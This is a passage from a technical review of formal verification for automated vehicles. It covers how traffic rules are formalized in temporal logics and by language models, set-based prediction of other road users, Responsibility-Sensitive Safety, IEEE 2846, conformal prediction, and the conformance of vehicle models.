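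Courts also resolve conflicts that the legislature left open. In the Netherlands, drivers who reverse, turn or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can contradict the ordinary priority rules. The legislation did not settle which duty prevails, so anyone writing these rules as a formula before 2002 would have had to guess. That year, the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the duty for these manoeuvres comes first.

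In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll describe an unresolved conflict between two rules in the German traffic code (StVO). Where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. But traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, and the StVO does not make either rule an exception to the other. After a crash during a merge like this, the drivers often share the blame, and a formula that is either true or false cannot represent how much each was at fault.

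*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that formalizing the law is not generally considered permissible in jurisprudence. Undefined terms create uncertainty, but they also keep the law flexible and let it develop. The paper proposes a formal method but does not claim that using it guarantees legal compliance.

### The formalizers' reply

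Those who favor formalizing traffic law reply that a car, unlike a court, has exact data, and that it needs thresholds anyway. Its software determines the speed difference at which it overtakes, whether or not anyone has written that value down as a rule.

Prakken accepts much of this. He calls traffic law "rather precise and uncontroversial" and points out that it is shorter and more stable than tax or social security law. He wants a formal specification even for a car that learns to drive from data, because engineers must be able to trace its behaviour back to the rules. For the less vague terms, he thinks engineers need only a policy that complies and don't have to define each term's full legal meaning. He suggests that government and industry develop such policies together as standards, perhaps drawing on the guidelines insurers use to settle liability among themselves.

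His treatment of exceptions shows how far logic can go. Dutch drivers must keep to the right, except in a motorway traffic jam or when a police officer directs them elsewhere. Prakken turns the priorities between these rules into explicit exceptions, roughly like this:

on_public_road ∧ ¬exception → keep_right

exception ⇔ motorway_jam ∨ officer_directs_elsewhere ∨ …

His version also contains the dots. A program can include every exception that the legislation names, but not those that courts have yet to recognise.

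Engineers can often avoid the uncertainty by choosing a threshold so strict that any court would accept it. This works for following distance, where a longer gap is nearly always legal. It fails when being strict about one vague duty breaches another. Google once limited its cars to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, for safety, and Californian police stopped one driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it. Prakken thinks this would also have broken Article 5 in the Netherlands. But the range of speeds between dangerous and obstructive is usually wide, so a car can stay within it without anyone knowing its exact limits.

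These replies make a strong case for formalizing most specific rules. But the general duties still apply, so a car proven to obey every formula could break the law.

### What different logics can express

Even the checker that Rizaldi and colleagues generated with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL depends on definitions that may differ from the courts'. According to Esterle and colleagues, its definition of overtaking requires a car to change lanes, pass a vehicle and return to its original lane, whereas German courts require only the passing. A car that passes a lorry without leaving the left lane would be overtaking in court but not under that definition.

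Esterle and colleagues write rules for dual carriageways in LTL, each in the form "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds". They add every exception to the premise in negated form. The ban on passing on the right, for instance, does not apply in dense traffic, in built-up areas away from motorways, or in certain lanes for entering and leaving the carriageway. Some duties become weaker when formalized. The StVO requires drivers to move back to the right as soon as possible after overtaking, but the formalized rule only forbids moving back before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind.

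For the UK, Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, start from LTL versions of three Highway Code rules. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap. With U for "until", its formula is

stop_sign → G( stop U ( safe_gap ∧ ( safe_gap U enter ) ) ).

An "until" statement is already true if its second part holds from the start. So a car that has a safe gap from its arrival until it enters the junction satisfies the part inside the outer brackets without stopping, although the rule requires it to stop regardless of traffic. The German rule R-IN1 avoids this by requiring a three-second standstill, which LTL cannot express.

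LTL also treats "safe gap" as a single yes-or-no fact. Schwammberger and Alves therefore use a spatial logic that describes how occupied and free stretches of road follow one another. In this logic, re(E) ⌢ free means that the road directly ahead of the stretch occupied by car E is free. Their model has no pavements, so it can represent a pedestrian who is blocking the road or about to block it, but not one walking towards the kerb.

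*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) adds time by turning the rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks. Alves and Schwammberger plan to run the automata for different rules side by side to find contradictions, such as between a red light and a green arrow that permits turning. The logic can describe where a safe gap has to be, but the size of the gap remains an unspecified constant because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. An engineer or a court still has to set it.

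Other researchers focus on exceptions. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke (2022) express German rules in MTL and distinguish violations from exceptions, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it. Without this distinction, a monitor would report a violation whenever a car lawfully departed from a rule. Bhuiyan encodes the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission and lets one rule override another. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), he checked the results by having experts interpret simulated overtaking scenarios.

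### Overtaking in Germany and China

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, formalize Chinese motorway rules as inequalities. The requirement to overtake at a sufficient speed has the same form in their version as in the German one:

G( overtaking(ego, o) → v_ego ≥ v_o + Δv )

The two versions differ in what they count as overtaking and in the margin Δv.

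| | Germany (Esterle and colleagues) | China (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | passing another vehicle | less than 20 s from reaching a slower vehicle ahead, while moving sideways at over 0.25 m/s |
| Margin Δv | 10 km/h | 15 m/s |
| Source of the margin | court rulings on lorries | statistical analysis |
| Condition for changing lanes | safe distance to the new follower | over 2.3 s from a collision and over 14 m away |

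The Chinese definition of overtaking applies only when the monitor does not know what the planner intends.

Neither margin comes directly from a statute. The StVO requires a "substantially higher" speed, and Esterle and colleagues apply the courts' figure for lorries to cars because they found no other. The Chinese margin of 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, probably has the wrong unit. With that margin, a car driving at China's general motorway limit of 120 km/h could overtake only vehicles driving at 66 km/h or less, so it would have to stay behind a lorry driving at 80 km/h. A margin of 15 km/h would be close to the German one.

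A legislature can remove the vagueness by putting numbers in the law, as the Chinese regulations do for following distance. A car driving faster than 100 km/h must keep at least 100 metres from the vehicle ahead, and a slower one at least 50 metres. For two cars at 120 km/h, the German formula R_G1 with its published parameters requires about 13 metres.

Ma and colleagues report that their program raised overall compliance from 13.85% to 84.46% on recorded Chinese motorway traffic. These percentages measure compliance with the chosen thresholds, so they are only as meaningful as those thresholds. Four of the researchers work at the Chinese police ministry's institute for traffic management. This is unusually close cooperation with an authority, but it does not amount to official approval.

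### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and people have to repeat the work for each country and each change in the law. By November 2026, language models had become the most common tool for translating ordinary sentences into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). An early system for traffic rules, TR2MTL (2024), prompted a model to reason step by step and relied on a person to check the resulting MTL formulas.

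Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, removed the person from the process. They gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line, and asked for programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules. They then judged the results by hand:

- With the rules in ordinary language and 19 worked examples, the model translated 60% correctly.
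- With the rules already rewritten in a simplified English, and again 19 examples, it managed 55%.
- With no examples, but with instructions to identify who must do what, describe the scene and only then write the logic, it managed 75%.

The best method got only three more rules right than the next best, so a different set of rules could easily change the order. For 17 of the 20 rules, at least one method was right, but somebody would have to know which method to trust for each rule.

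A careful lawyer would notice most of the errors. The model wrote "and" instead of "or" for a lane meant for driving straight on or turning left. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because they did not connect the ban to the narrow lane. A rule such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, partly because Prolog has no operators for time. The model also produced predicates such as safe_distance without giving a number for what counts as safe.

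In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road* (Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, translated UK traffic rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert to Prolog. Reviewers judged three of four translations faithful to the source but only one fully correct. The model failed in both attempts to repair a syntax error.

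One of their worked examples shows the model mishandling an exception. The Highway Code lets a driver continue at an amber light only after crossing the stop line, or when so close to it that stopping might cause a collision. The model produced two rules: the car must stop if the light is not green, and it may continue if the light is amber and one of those conditions holds. Amber is not green, so whenever the second rule applies, the first does too, and the car is both required to stop and allowed to continue. A human reader would treat the second rule as an exception to the first, but nothing in the output marks it as one.

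Dal Pont and colleagues also ask what to do with advice such as "watch out for cyclists". It is unclear what such a rule would add to the behaviour of a car that constantly scans its entire surroundings.

The pipeline in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* derives requirements as text rather than formulas. It matches 310 Chinese legal provisions to types of traffic scene, then uses a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract what a driver must and must not do in each scene. The results scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as high as the best alternative. The score measures how many words match a human-written reference text, so a sentence missing only the word "not" would score almost perfectly.

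The same researchers used the derived requirements to monitor 20 automated driving systems on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly, for instance to emergency vehicles or pedestrians, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is good evidence that a machine can apply clear rules, such as the ban on crossing a double solid line, the way people do.

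Current models are much stronger than the three in these studies and would probably make fewer logical errors. But if the law doesn't specify a numerical threshold, even a better model can't extract one from it. Zin and colleagues conclude that such thresholds have to come from outside the model, for example from policy, and that experts must still check whether the rules are legally sound.

### Official data on limits and signs

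Much of what a car needs to know is already exact, such as the speed limit on a particular street or the hours when a bus lane operates. The difficulty is getting this information to the car in a reliable form, and several public bodies are working on it:

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing standards for publishing traffic regulations electronically, under the name METR (Management for Electronic Traffic Regulations).
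- In the UK, local authorities set many restrictions through traffic regulation orders. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require authorities to supply these orders as digital data.
- The US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of regulations for automated vehicles in 2021, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*.

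Researchers have also built unofficial versions. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* attaches its derived requirements to more than 1,500 kilometres of mapped roads in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. Any mistake the language model makes in deriving those requirements also ends up in the map.

Official data would make a rule such as R_G3, on speed limits, much easier to check, because the posted limit would come from the authority that set it. It would do little for R_G1, on keeping a sufficient distance, because the German authorities have no single number to enter for that distance. A database also cannot cover everything that happens on the road. In Dutch law, temporary signs take priority over permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions take priority over both, so the car still has to recognise an officer waving it through a red light.

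### What would settle the question

The clearest answer would be a court ruling that a car meets its duty under section 4(1) of the StVO if it keeps the distance required by a particular formula. A regulator could do much the same by publishing the formula as an accepted way of complying. Numbers already enter the law one at a time, as with the courts' 10 km/h figure for overtaking lorries and the distances in the German schedule of fines. Even with an endorsed formula, the general duties would still apply, and a court could find that a car had kept its distance but been driven without due consideration.

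Without waiting for an endorsement, researchers could reconstruct traffic incidents that courts have already decided, run the formulas on them and count how often the results differ from the rulings. Tests on ordinary recordings, such as those by Maierhofer and colleagues, show how often drivers break a formula but not whether a judge would agree that they broke the law. The direction of each disagreement would matter as much as the number, because a formula that is stricter than the judges usually just delays the car, while a more lenient one allows an illegal plan to be verified as compliant.

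## Can the car assume that other road users obey the rules?

A car whose formulas matched the law perfectly would still share the road with people who break it. Legal safety guarantees collision-free driving only while other road users obey the rules, so its value depends on how often they do and on what happens when they don't.

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, has the car allow for every behaviour by other road users that is both physically possible and legal. This covers emergency braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes, but not driving at 120 km/h through a town. A car that allowed for everything physically possible could hardly drive at all, while one that allowed only for the most likely behaviour may cause a collision when somebody does something unlikely.

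### How set-based prediction works

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) express what the car assumes about other road users as a list of limits based on physics and the Vienna Convention. The default limits are suggestions that anyone using the method can change.

| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking, in any direction | 8 m/s² for vehicles, 3.5 for cyclists, 1 for pedestrians |
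| Highest possible speed | 70 m/s for vehicles, 12 for cyclists, 2 for pedestrians |
| Engine power | above 7 m/s, a vehicle's possible acceleration falls as its speed rises |
| Speed limit | the posted limit times a speeding factor of 1.2 |
| Reversing | forbidden |
| Steering | no turns tighter than the vehicle's turning circle |
| Lanes | stay on the road; change only to lanes with the same direction of travel |
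| Priority | keep out of areas where others have right of way |
| Safe distance | keep it behind the ego vehicle and when merging in front of it |

The software computes the areas that a road user could reach under one or a few of these limits at a time, then keeps only the overlap. A lawful movement satisfies every limit, so it lies in the overlap. If the software leaves out a traffic rule, the overlap becomes larger but still contains all lawful behaviour. An incomplete set of rules is therefore less of a problem here than in a monitor, which misses violations of any rule it lacks.

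The acceleration limit gives the simplest area. *SPOT*, Koschi and Althoff's paper on their open-source prediction tool, describes it as a circle. The centre is where the vehicle would be if it kept its present velocity, and the radius is ½·a·t². With a limit of 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three.

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h on a straight road with a 50 km/h limit and two lanes in its direction. The table shows where the center of the car could be after three seconds, measured from its current position.

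| Limits applied | Nearest | Farthest | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 6 m | 78 m | up to 36 m each way |
| … and no reversing | 12 m | 78 m | up to 36 m each way |
| … and engine power and speed limit | 12 m | 49 m | up to 36 m each way |
| … and lanes | 12 m | 49 m | within the two lanes |

The circle covers about 4,070 square metres. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, the remaining strip covers about 260 square metres, and the software adds the size of the car to it.

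The safe-distance limit also removes the area directly in front of the ego vehicle, where nobody may merge, from the space that other vehicles are predicted to reach. Because the software subtracts this area, it must underestimate the area's size rather than overestimate it. In test drives on multi-lane roads, the limit left the ego vehicle enough free space. Without it, the software would have had to assume that any passing car might cut in at once. However, the limit relies on drivers to keep their distance, and more than a third of those in the German motorway recordings did not.

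### When somebody breaks a rule

In every planning cycle, the software checks whether each road user is still within the assumed limits. If a car drives at 70 km/h where the speed limit is 50, its speeding factor rises to 1.5 (the measured 1.4 plus a margin of 0.1), so the prediction allows for 75 km/h. If a car moves into a lane for oncoming traffic, the software stops assuming that it will keep to lanes in its own direction. Each change applies only to the road user that broke the rule.

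Losing one assumption can disable several others. The software measures speed, engine power and reversing along the lanes, so its limits on them no longer work if a car leaves the mapped road. Only the limits on acceleration and top speed remain, and in the example the area grows from 260 square metres back to 4,070.

When another road user breaks a rule, the verification layer predicts a larger area that they could occupy. The car's next plan can take this area into account, but Pek's proof covers the stored fallback plan only against the smaller area predicted earlier, so the layer has to find a new fallback. There was enough time to do this in Althoff and Dolan's test with an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

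At higher speeds, the ego vehicle may not have enough time to avoid a car that breaks the rules. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are each driving at 25 m/s when the oncoming car crosses the centre line. The ego vehicle needs 0.3 seconds to react and 0.7 seconds to move two metres onto the shoulder at 8 m/s². In that second, the gap between the cars shrinks by 50 metres. If the gap was shorter than that when the oncoming car crossed the line, the software drops its assumption too late to avoid a collision.

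A cut-in can also leave too little room, though the resulting collision is often milder. Suppose a car moves in five metres ahead of the ego vehicle while both are travelling at 30 m/s, then brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes equally hard 0.3 seconds later, it needs a gap of nine metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of 2.4 m/s.

The claim in Koschi's abstract that rule violations do not compromise safety is too strong. The 2020 paper is more careful and recommends fail-safe trajectories and a mode that reduces the severity of unavoidable collisions. In both examples, the ego vehicle's passengers are in a crash even though the vehicle may not be at fault.

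### Road users the car cannot see

The ego vehicle also has to allow for people and vehicles that it has not detected. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the car is certain to detect every road user. Anyone else must enter across its edge, so the software places imagined road users there:

- Where the edge crosses the ego vehicle's own lane ahead, it places a stationary obstacle, so the car must be able to stop before the part it cannot see.
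- Where a road that crosses or joins the ego vehicle's path disappears from view, it places a vehicle that could have any speed from zero to 1.2 times the limit. It adds a cyclist if cyclists could cross there.
- Where pedestrians could appear, it places one who could be walking in any direction.

The software then predicts their movements the same way it does for detected road users. It can leave out an imagined vehicle if another one already covers its possible movements.

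In a simulated intersection in Munich, two vehicles and a cyclist blocked the ego vehicle's view, and its sensors reached only 33 metres. To account for what the ego vehicle could not see, the software added three imagined moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. If 33 metres of a crossing road with a 50 km/h limit are visible, an imagined car just out of view, travelling at 60 km/h, would reach the ego vehicle's path in two seconds. The ego vehicle can pull out only if it can clear the crossing by then or still stop before entering it. As the ego vehicle creeps forward, it sees further along the road, so the imagined car starts from further away.

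### Pedestrians

Pedestrians need a separate model because they can turn on the spot and do not follow lanes. *Set-based prediction of pedestrians in urban environments considering formalized traffic rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) combines limits on walking with rules about where pedestrians may cross. Pedestrians often disregard those rules, so the limits adapt to what they do. For example, the prediction can let a person cross the road roughly at right angles, with a deviation that depends on which way they are facing.

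In November 2018, Koschi and Althoff tested the method with a self-driving BMW 5 Series in a car park. Its planner followed a fixed path at 2 m/s and ignored pedestrians. When the area that a pedestrian might reach overlapped the path, the car carried out its last verified plan and stopped in front of him. It drove on a few seconds later, after he had walked away. The model's limit on his acceleration was 2 m/s², twice the default.

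### How often the limits failed on the road

Koschi and Althoff also ran the prediction in a BMW 7 Series on public roads on the afternoon of 13 March 2019. The car made four trips along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich, with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. It predicted other road users' movements live, but they computed the car's own motion plans afterwards because they did not yet have official approval for the car to follow those plans.

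The software made 163,715 predictions for detected road users and 211,863 for imagined ones. The table shows how often it had to relax a limit for a detected road user that could move. The revised values include the safety margins.

| Limit | Default | Share of cases | Average revised value | Highest revised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: acceleration | 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.5 m/s² | 15.1 m/s² |
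| Vehicles: speeding factor | 1.2 | 0.21% | 1.43 | 3.36 |
| Vehicles: no reversing | – | 2.01% | – | – |
| Vehicles: lanes and road | – | 2.27% | – | – |
| Cyclists: acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% | 4.6 m/s² | 7.9 m/s² |
| Cyclists: lanes and road | – | 31.07% | – | – |
| Pedestrians: acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.2 m/s² | 7.4 m/s² |
| Pedestrians: speed | 2 m/s | 5.83% | 3.4 m/s | 6.8 m/s |

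The software almost certainly counted the same person again in each planning cycle, because the totals include 15,650 pedestrians on 68 kilometres of road. These percentages are therefore not shares of people, and 0.21% is not the share of drivers who exceeded the speed limit by more than a fifth.

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to measurement errors and an incomplete map. The highest recorded vehicle acceleration supports this, because ordinary tyres cannot produce it. Some cyclists were counted as leaving the road because the map had no lane for them. But the pedestrian limits are too low even without such errors, since anyone who jogs exceeds 2 m/s. Under the model, a person standing six metres from the ego vehicle's path needs at least three seconds to reach it, but someone running at 4.6 m/s gets there in 1.3 seconds.

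The planner failed to find a new safe trajectory in only a few situations. In one of them, the software had no information about priority, so it assumed that an oncoming vehicle might turn across the ego vehicle's lane. The drives did not test how the software handles road users hidden behind parked cars or buildings, because it treated the field of view as an unobstructed rectangle. Four trips on one afternoon are also too few to show how people drive at night or in other places.

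The prediction took 9.86 milliseconds per cycle on average, for a two-second horizon and with the processor slowed to 1.2 GHz. Koschi and Althoff consider this fast enough for 50 plans per second. However, the standard deviation was 12.02 milliseconds, so some cycles must have taken longer than the 20 milliseconds available at that rate. They attribute most of the slow cycles to other software on the same computer.

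*Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) computes only how far another vehicle can move in one direction, such as towards the ego vehicle. This took a third as long as computing the full reachable set, but the result fell up to 4.8% short of that set, so a proof would need an additional margin.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

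A team at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a different model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses the legal duty of care as rules for everyone on the road. Drivers must not hit others from behind or cut in recklessly, and they must be careful where visibility is poor. They must also treat right of way as something others give them, and avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

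For two cars driving in the same direction, the required gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. This is the formula in R_G1, except that the rear car may still be accelerating when the front car brakes. With the values used for R_G1 and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the gap at 130 km/h rises from 14 to 17 metres.

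When a gap becomes too short, RSS prescribes a proper response. The rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. A similar rule covers cars that move towards each other sideways. Whoever fails to respond properly is responsible for a resulting collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that if everyone responds properly, nobody collides. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to confirm this result for cars driving one behind the other.

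The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f. Choosing an extremely high b_f would avoid this, but the ego vehicle would then have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

RSS and set-based prediction differ most after another road user has broken a rule. RSS requires the ego vehicle to try to evade, on the assumption that the other car keeps its present acceleration or braking. Koschi and Althoff's set-based prediction instead covers more behaviours than it did before the violation. Their method can prove an escape safe against all of these behaviours, but it may not find one. The RSS manoeuvre is easier to find but works only if the other car behaves as assumed.

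RSS also permits more optimistic assumptions about hidden traffic. Suppose the car ahead hides a stationary vehicle and swerves around it at the last moment. To stop in time from 30 m/s, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 45 metres even if it braked at 10 m/s² without delay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that impractical, so they let the ego vehicle assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the assumption is wrong, the ego vehicle may hit the stationary vehicle. They concede that nobody is then clearly responsible, because the driver who swerved was not in the collision. Assuming a stationary obstacle, as Koschi and Althoff do, would prevent this crash but require the longer gap.

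RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out. Koschi and Althoff's method places an imagined pedestrian behind the car, but if their priority rule applies, the method also assumes that this pedestrian will stay out of the way of traffic. In that case, neither method protects a child who runs out anyway.

### IEEE 2846: what is reasonably foreseeable

The engineering association IEEE addressed these choices in standard 2846, published in April 2022. The standard requires developers to consider every behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the working group's overview, IEEE (2022), defines as technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate. Illegal behaviour can meet this test. In the standard's scenarios, pedestrians may cross against a signal and drivers may ignore the ego vehicle's right of way.

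For each scenario, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit, such as how hard the vehicle ahead can brake when the ego vehicle is following it, but it doesn't supply the numbers. In early 2022, the working group knew of only two such assumptions in existing regulations. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allow the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

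Koschi and Althoff assume that other cars brake at no more than 8 m/s², but the German limit allows 10 m/s². From 130 km/h, a car stops after 82 metres at 8 m/s² and after 65 metres at 10 m/s². The difference is larger than the 14-metre gap that R_G1 requires at that speed, so a car that brakes within the German limit could stop well short of the predicted area.

The working group also reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. Most of the average walking speeds it lists are between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, but one study measured a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s. Another entry is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A limit that covered every published value would be unreasonably high, but the default of 2 m/s excludes people who run for a bus. Someone therefore has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before the car may ignore it.

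A companion guide, IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose the values, validate them and update them as a scene develops. According to IEEE, neither the standard nor the guide guarantees that the whole system is safe, and the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction.

### Measured coverage instead of legal limits

Developers can also measure how people move and choose an area that contains their actual movements with a stated probability. They usually do this with conformal prediction, which, according to *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), does not depend on the type of model or how its errors are distributed. Suppose a network predicts where cars will be in two seconds, and developers measure its error in 99 recorded cases that they did not use for training. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as a radius. A circle of that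 radius around the next prediction contains the car's true position with at least 95% probability.

This requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning it could just as well have been any of them. It does not assume that road users obey the law. If 3% of drivers in the recordings ran red lights, their movements count too.

The method often achieves its target on average, but an average can hide failures in particular situations. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), coverage on motorways closely matched 95% after calibration. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) also came close to its targets overall, but in one example the prediction for seven seconds ahead had the car going straight on when it actually turned left. The paper concludes that different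 kinds of scenario need separate calibration.

The calibration also depends on which recordings are used. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeated the calibration 1,000 times with different random selections from a driving dataset. The standard method reached its 90% target on average, but too many individual calibrations fell below it, which matters because a manufacturer calibrates its cars only once. The paper's stricter methods corrected the shortfall by adjusting the size of the predicted area.

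The coverage guarantee is also weaker for a whole plan than for a single moment. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the risk of leaving the safe area at some point is at most the sum of the risks at each moment. A three-second plan with a check every quarter of a second has 12 checks. If each check has 95% coverage, the risks add up to 60%, so the plan as a whole is guaranteed 40% coverage. To guarantee 95% overall, each check would need about 99.6%. Developers can avoid some of this loss by calibrating on the error of a whole trajectory.

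Even 95% coverage for a whole trajectory would be low for a safety layer, since one prediction in 20 could miss. Predictions based on legal limits allow for much rarer behaviour, such as full braking on an empty road, but have no measured failure rate. Exchangeability can also fail when the ego vehicle's software changes, because people may react differently to a car that drives differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the same objection to simulators, which may be accurate for one driving policy and wrong for another.

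Developers could combine the two approaches by using measurements to set the limits. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates on whole drives because moments from the same drive are not independent. To apply this to the speeding factor, they could record the highest value on each drive and choose a limit that the next drive will stay below with 99% probability. That would require at least 99 comparable drives, but Koschi and Althoff had only four.

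## Do the models and sensors match the real car and road?

Besides assumptions about other road users, a proof relies on assumptions about the car and its sensors. A verification layer represents the ego vehicle's motion with a few equations and the traffic around it with a list of objects from its sensors. Its verdict holds on the road only if the real car and traffic differ from these representations by no more than the errors the layer allows for. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, compare formal methods with simulation and road tests, and rate formal methods lowest for the realism of their models because detailed models take too long to analyse.

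### When a model fits a car

No simple model predicts a car's path exactly, so engineers add uncertainty until the model predicts a set of positions large enough to contain the real one. The model is conformant if these predicted sets, called reachable sets, contain every measured behaviour of the car. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) define conformance for all possible manoeuvres, but note that engineers can only check it on a finite number of runs and cannot prove it in general.

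This form of conformance is enough for collision checks, which only compare sets of positions. Rules about the order of events need a stronger form. Suppose a model allows a car to drift one metre left or right and then stay there. If the real car is one metre left at one moment and one metre right at the next, both positions lie in the model's reachable sets, but no single motion in the model produces both. A proof that the car never drifts back across its lane would therefore be valid for the model but not for the real car.

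Trace conformance closes this gap by requiring the model to reproduce each recorded motion as a whole. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) state in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that properties written in LTL then carry over from the model to the real system. They tested both forms of conformance on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. Models fitted only for reachable sets reproduced none of the new motions, while trace-conformant models reproduced 97% to 98% of them with sets of nearly the same size. Trace conformance therefore seems worth requiring for rules that depend on past events, such as R_G1 with its three-second grace period.

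### From test drives to a tube around the plan

In 2017, Schürmann, Heß and colleagues, in *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, derived the uncertainty for a car from test drives. Their model has four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. They proceed as follows:

1. Drive a manoeuvre and record the requested steering and acceleration, along with the measured position, heading and speed.
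2. Give the model the same requests, and let a solver look for small disturbances and measurement errors that make it reproduce the recording.
3. If the solver finds none within the chosen bounds for any one of the drives, widen the bounds or improve the model.

The resulting bounds determine how far the car can stray from its plan. If nothing corrected a steering error of half a degree, a car travelling at 10 m/s with 2.7 metres between its axles would be about 0.6 metres off course after two seconds and 4 metres off after five. A feedback controller prevents this by steering back in proportion to the measured deviation. The remaining deviations form a tube around the plan. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) defines a tube as a sequence of sets, one per time step, that contain the tracking error for every permitted starting error and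 disturbance.

Schürmann and colleagues save time during driving by computing the tubes in advance for a library of two-second manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre may start with an error of up to 0.2 metres in each direction, 1.15° in heading and 0.2 m/s in speed. Its controller has to bring the car back within the same limits by the end, so that any manoeuvre can follow any other.

At the joins between manoeuvres, the car may be 0.2 metres too far to one side. A heading error of 1.15° moves a point four metres ahead of the rear axle another 0.08 metres. A car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres free on each side, so the two errors together leave about 0.47 metres. Between the joins, the tube can be wider.

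### Two cars, two sets of bounds

The 2017 bounds were based on recordings from FASCar2, the German Aerospace Center's automated car. Lützow and Althoff later fitted a similar model to recordings from EDGAR, another automated research car. Their program looks for the smallest uncertainty that contains all the data.

| | FASCar2 (Schürmann and colleagues) | EDGAR (Lützow and Althoff) |
|---|---|---|
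| Data for the bounds | 5 lane changes at 10 m/s | 84 short recordings |
| Error in measured position | 0.025 m | 2.82 m and 1.84 m in the two map directions |
| Error in measured speed | 0.075 m/s | 0.79 m/s |
| Disturbance in acceleration | 0.03 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Disturbance in steering | 0.5° | practically none |
| Check on separate recordings | none | 304 recordings, 98.9% of measurements inside |

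The position errors differ by a factor of about 100. With EDGAR's smaller value, a car two metres wide could be anywhere in a strip 5.7 metres wide, so a layer using that bound could not even prove that the car stays in its lane.

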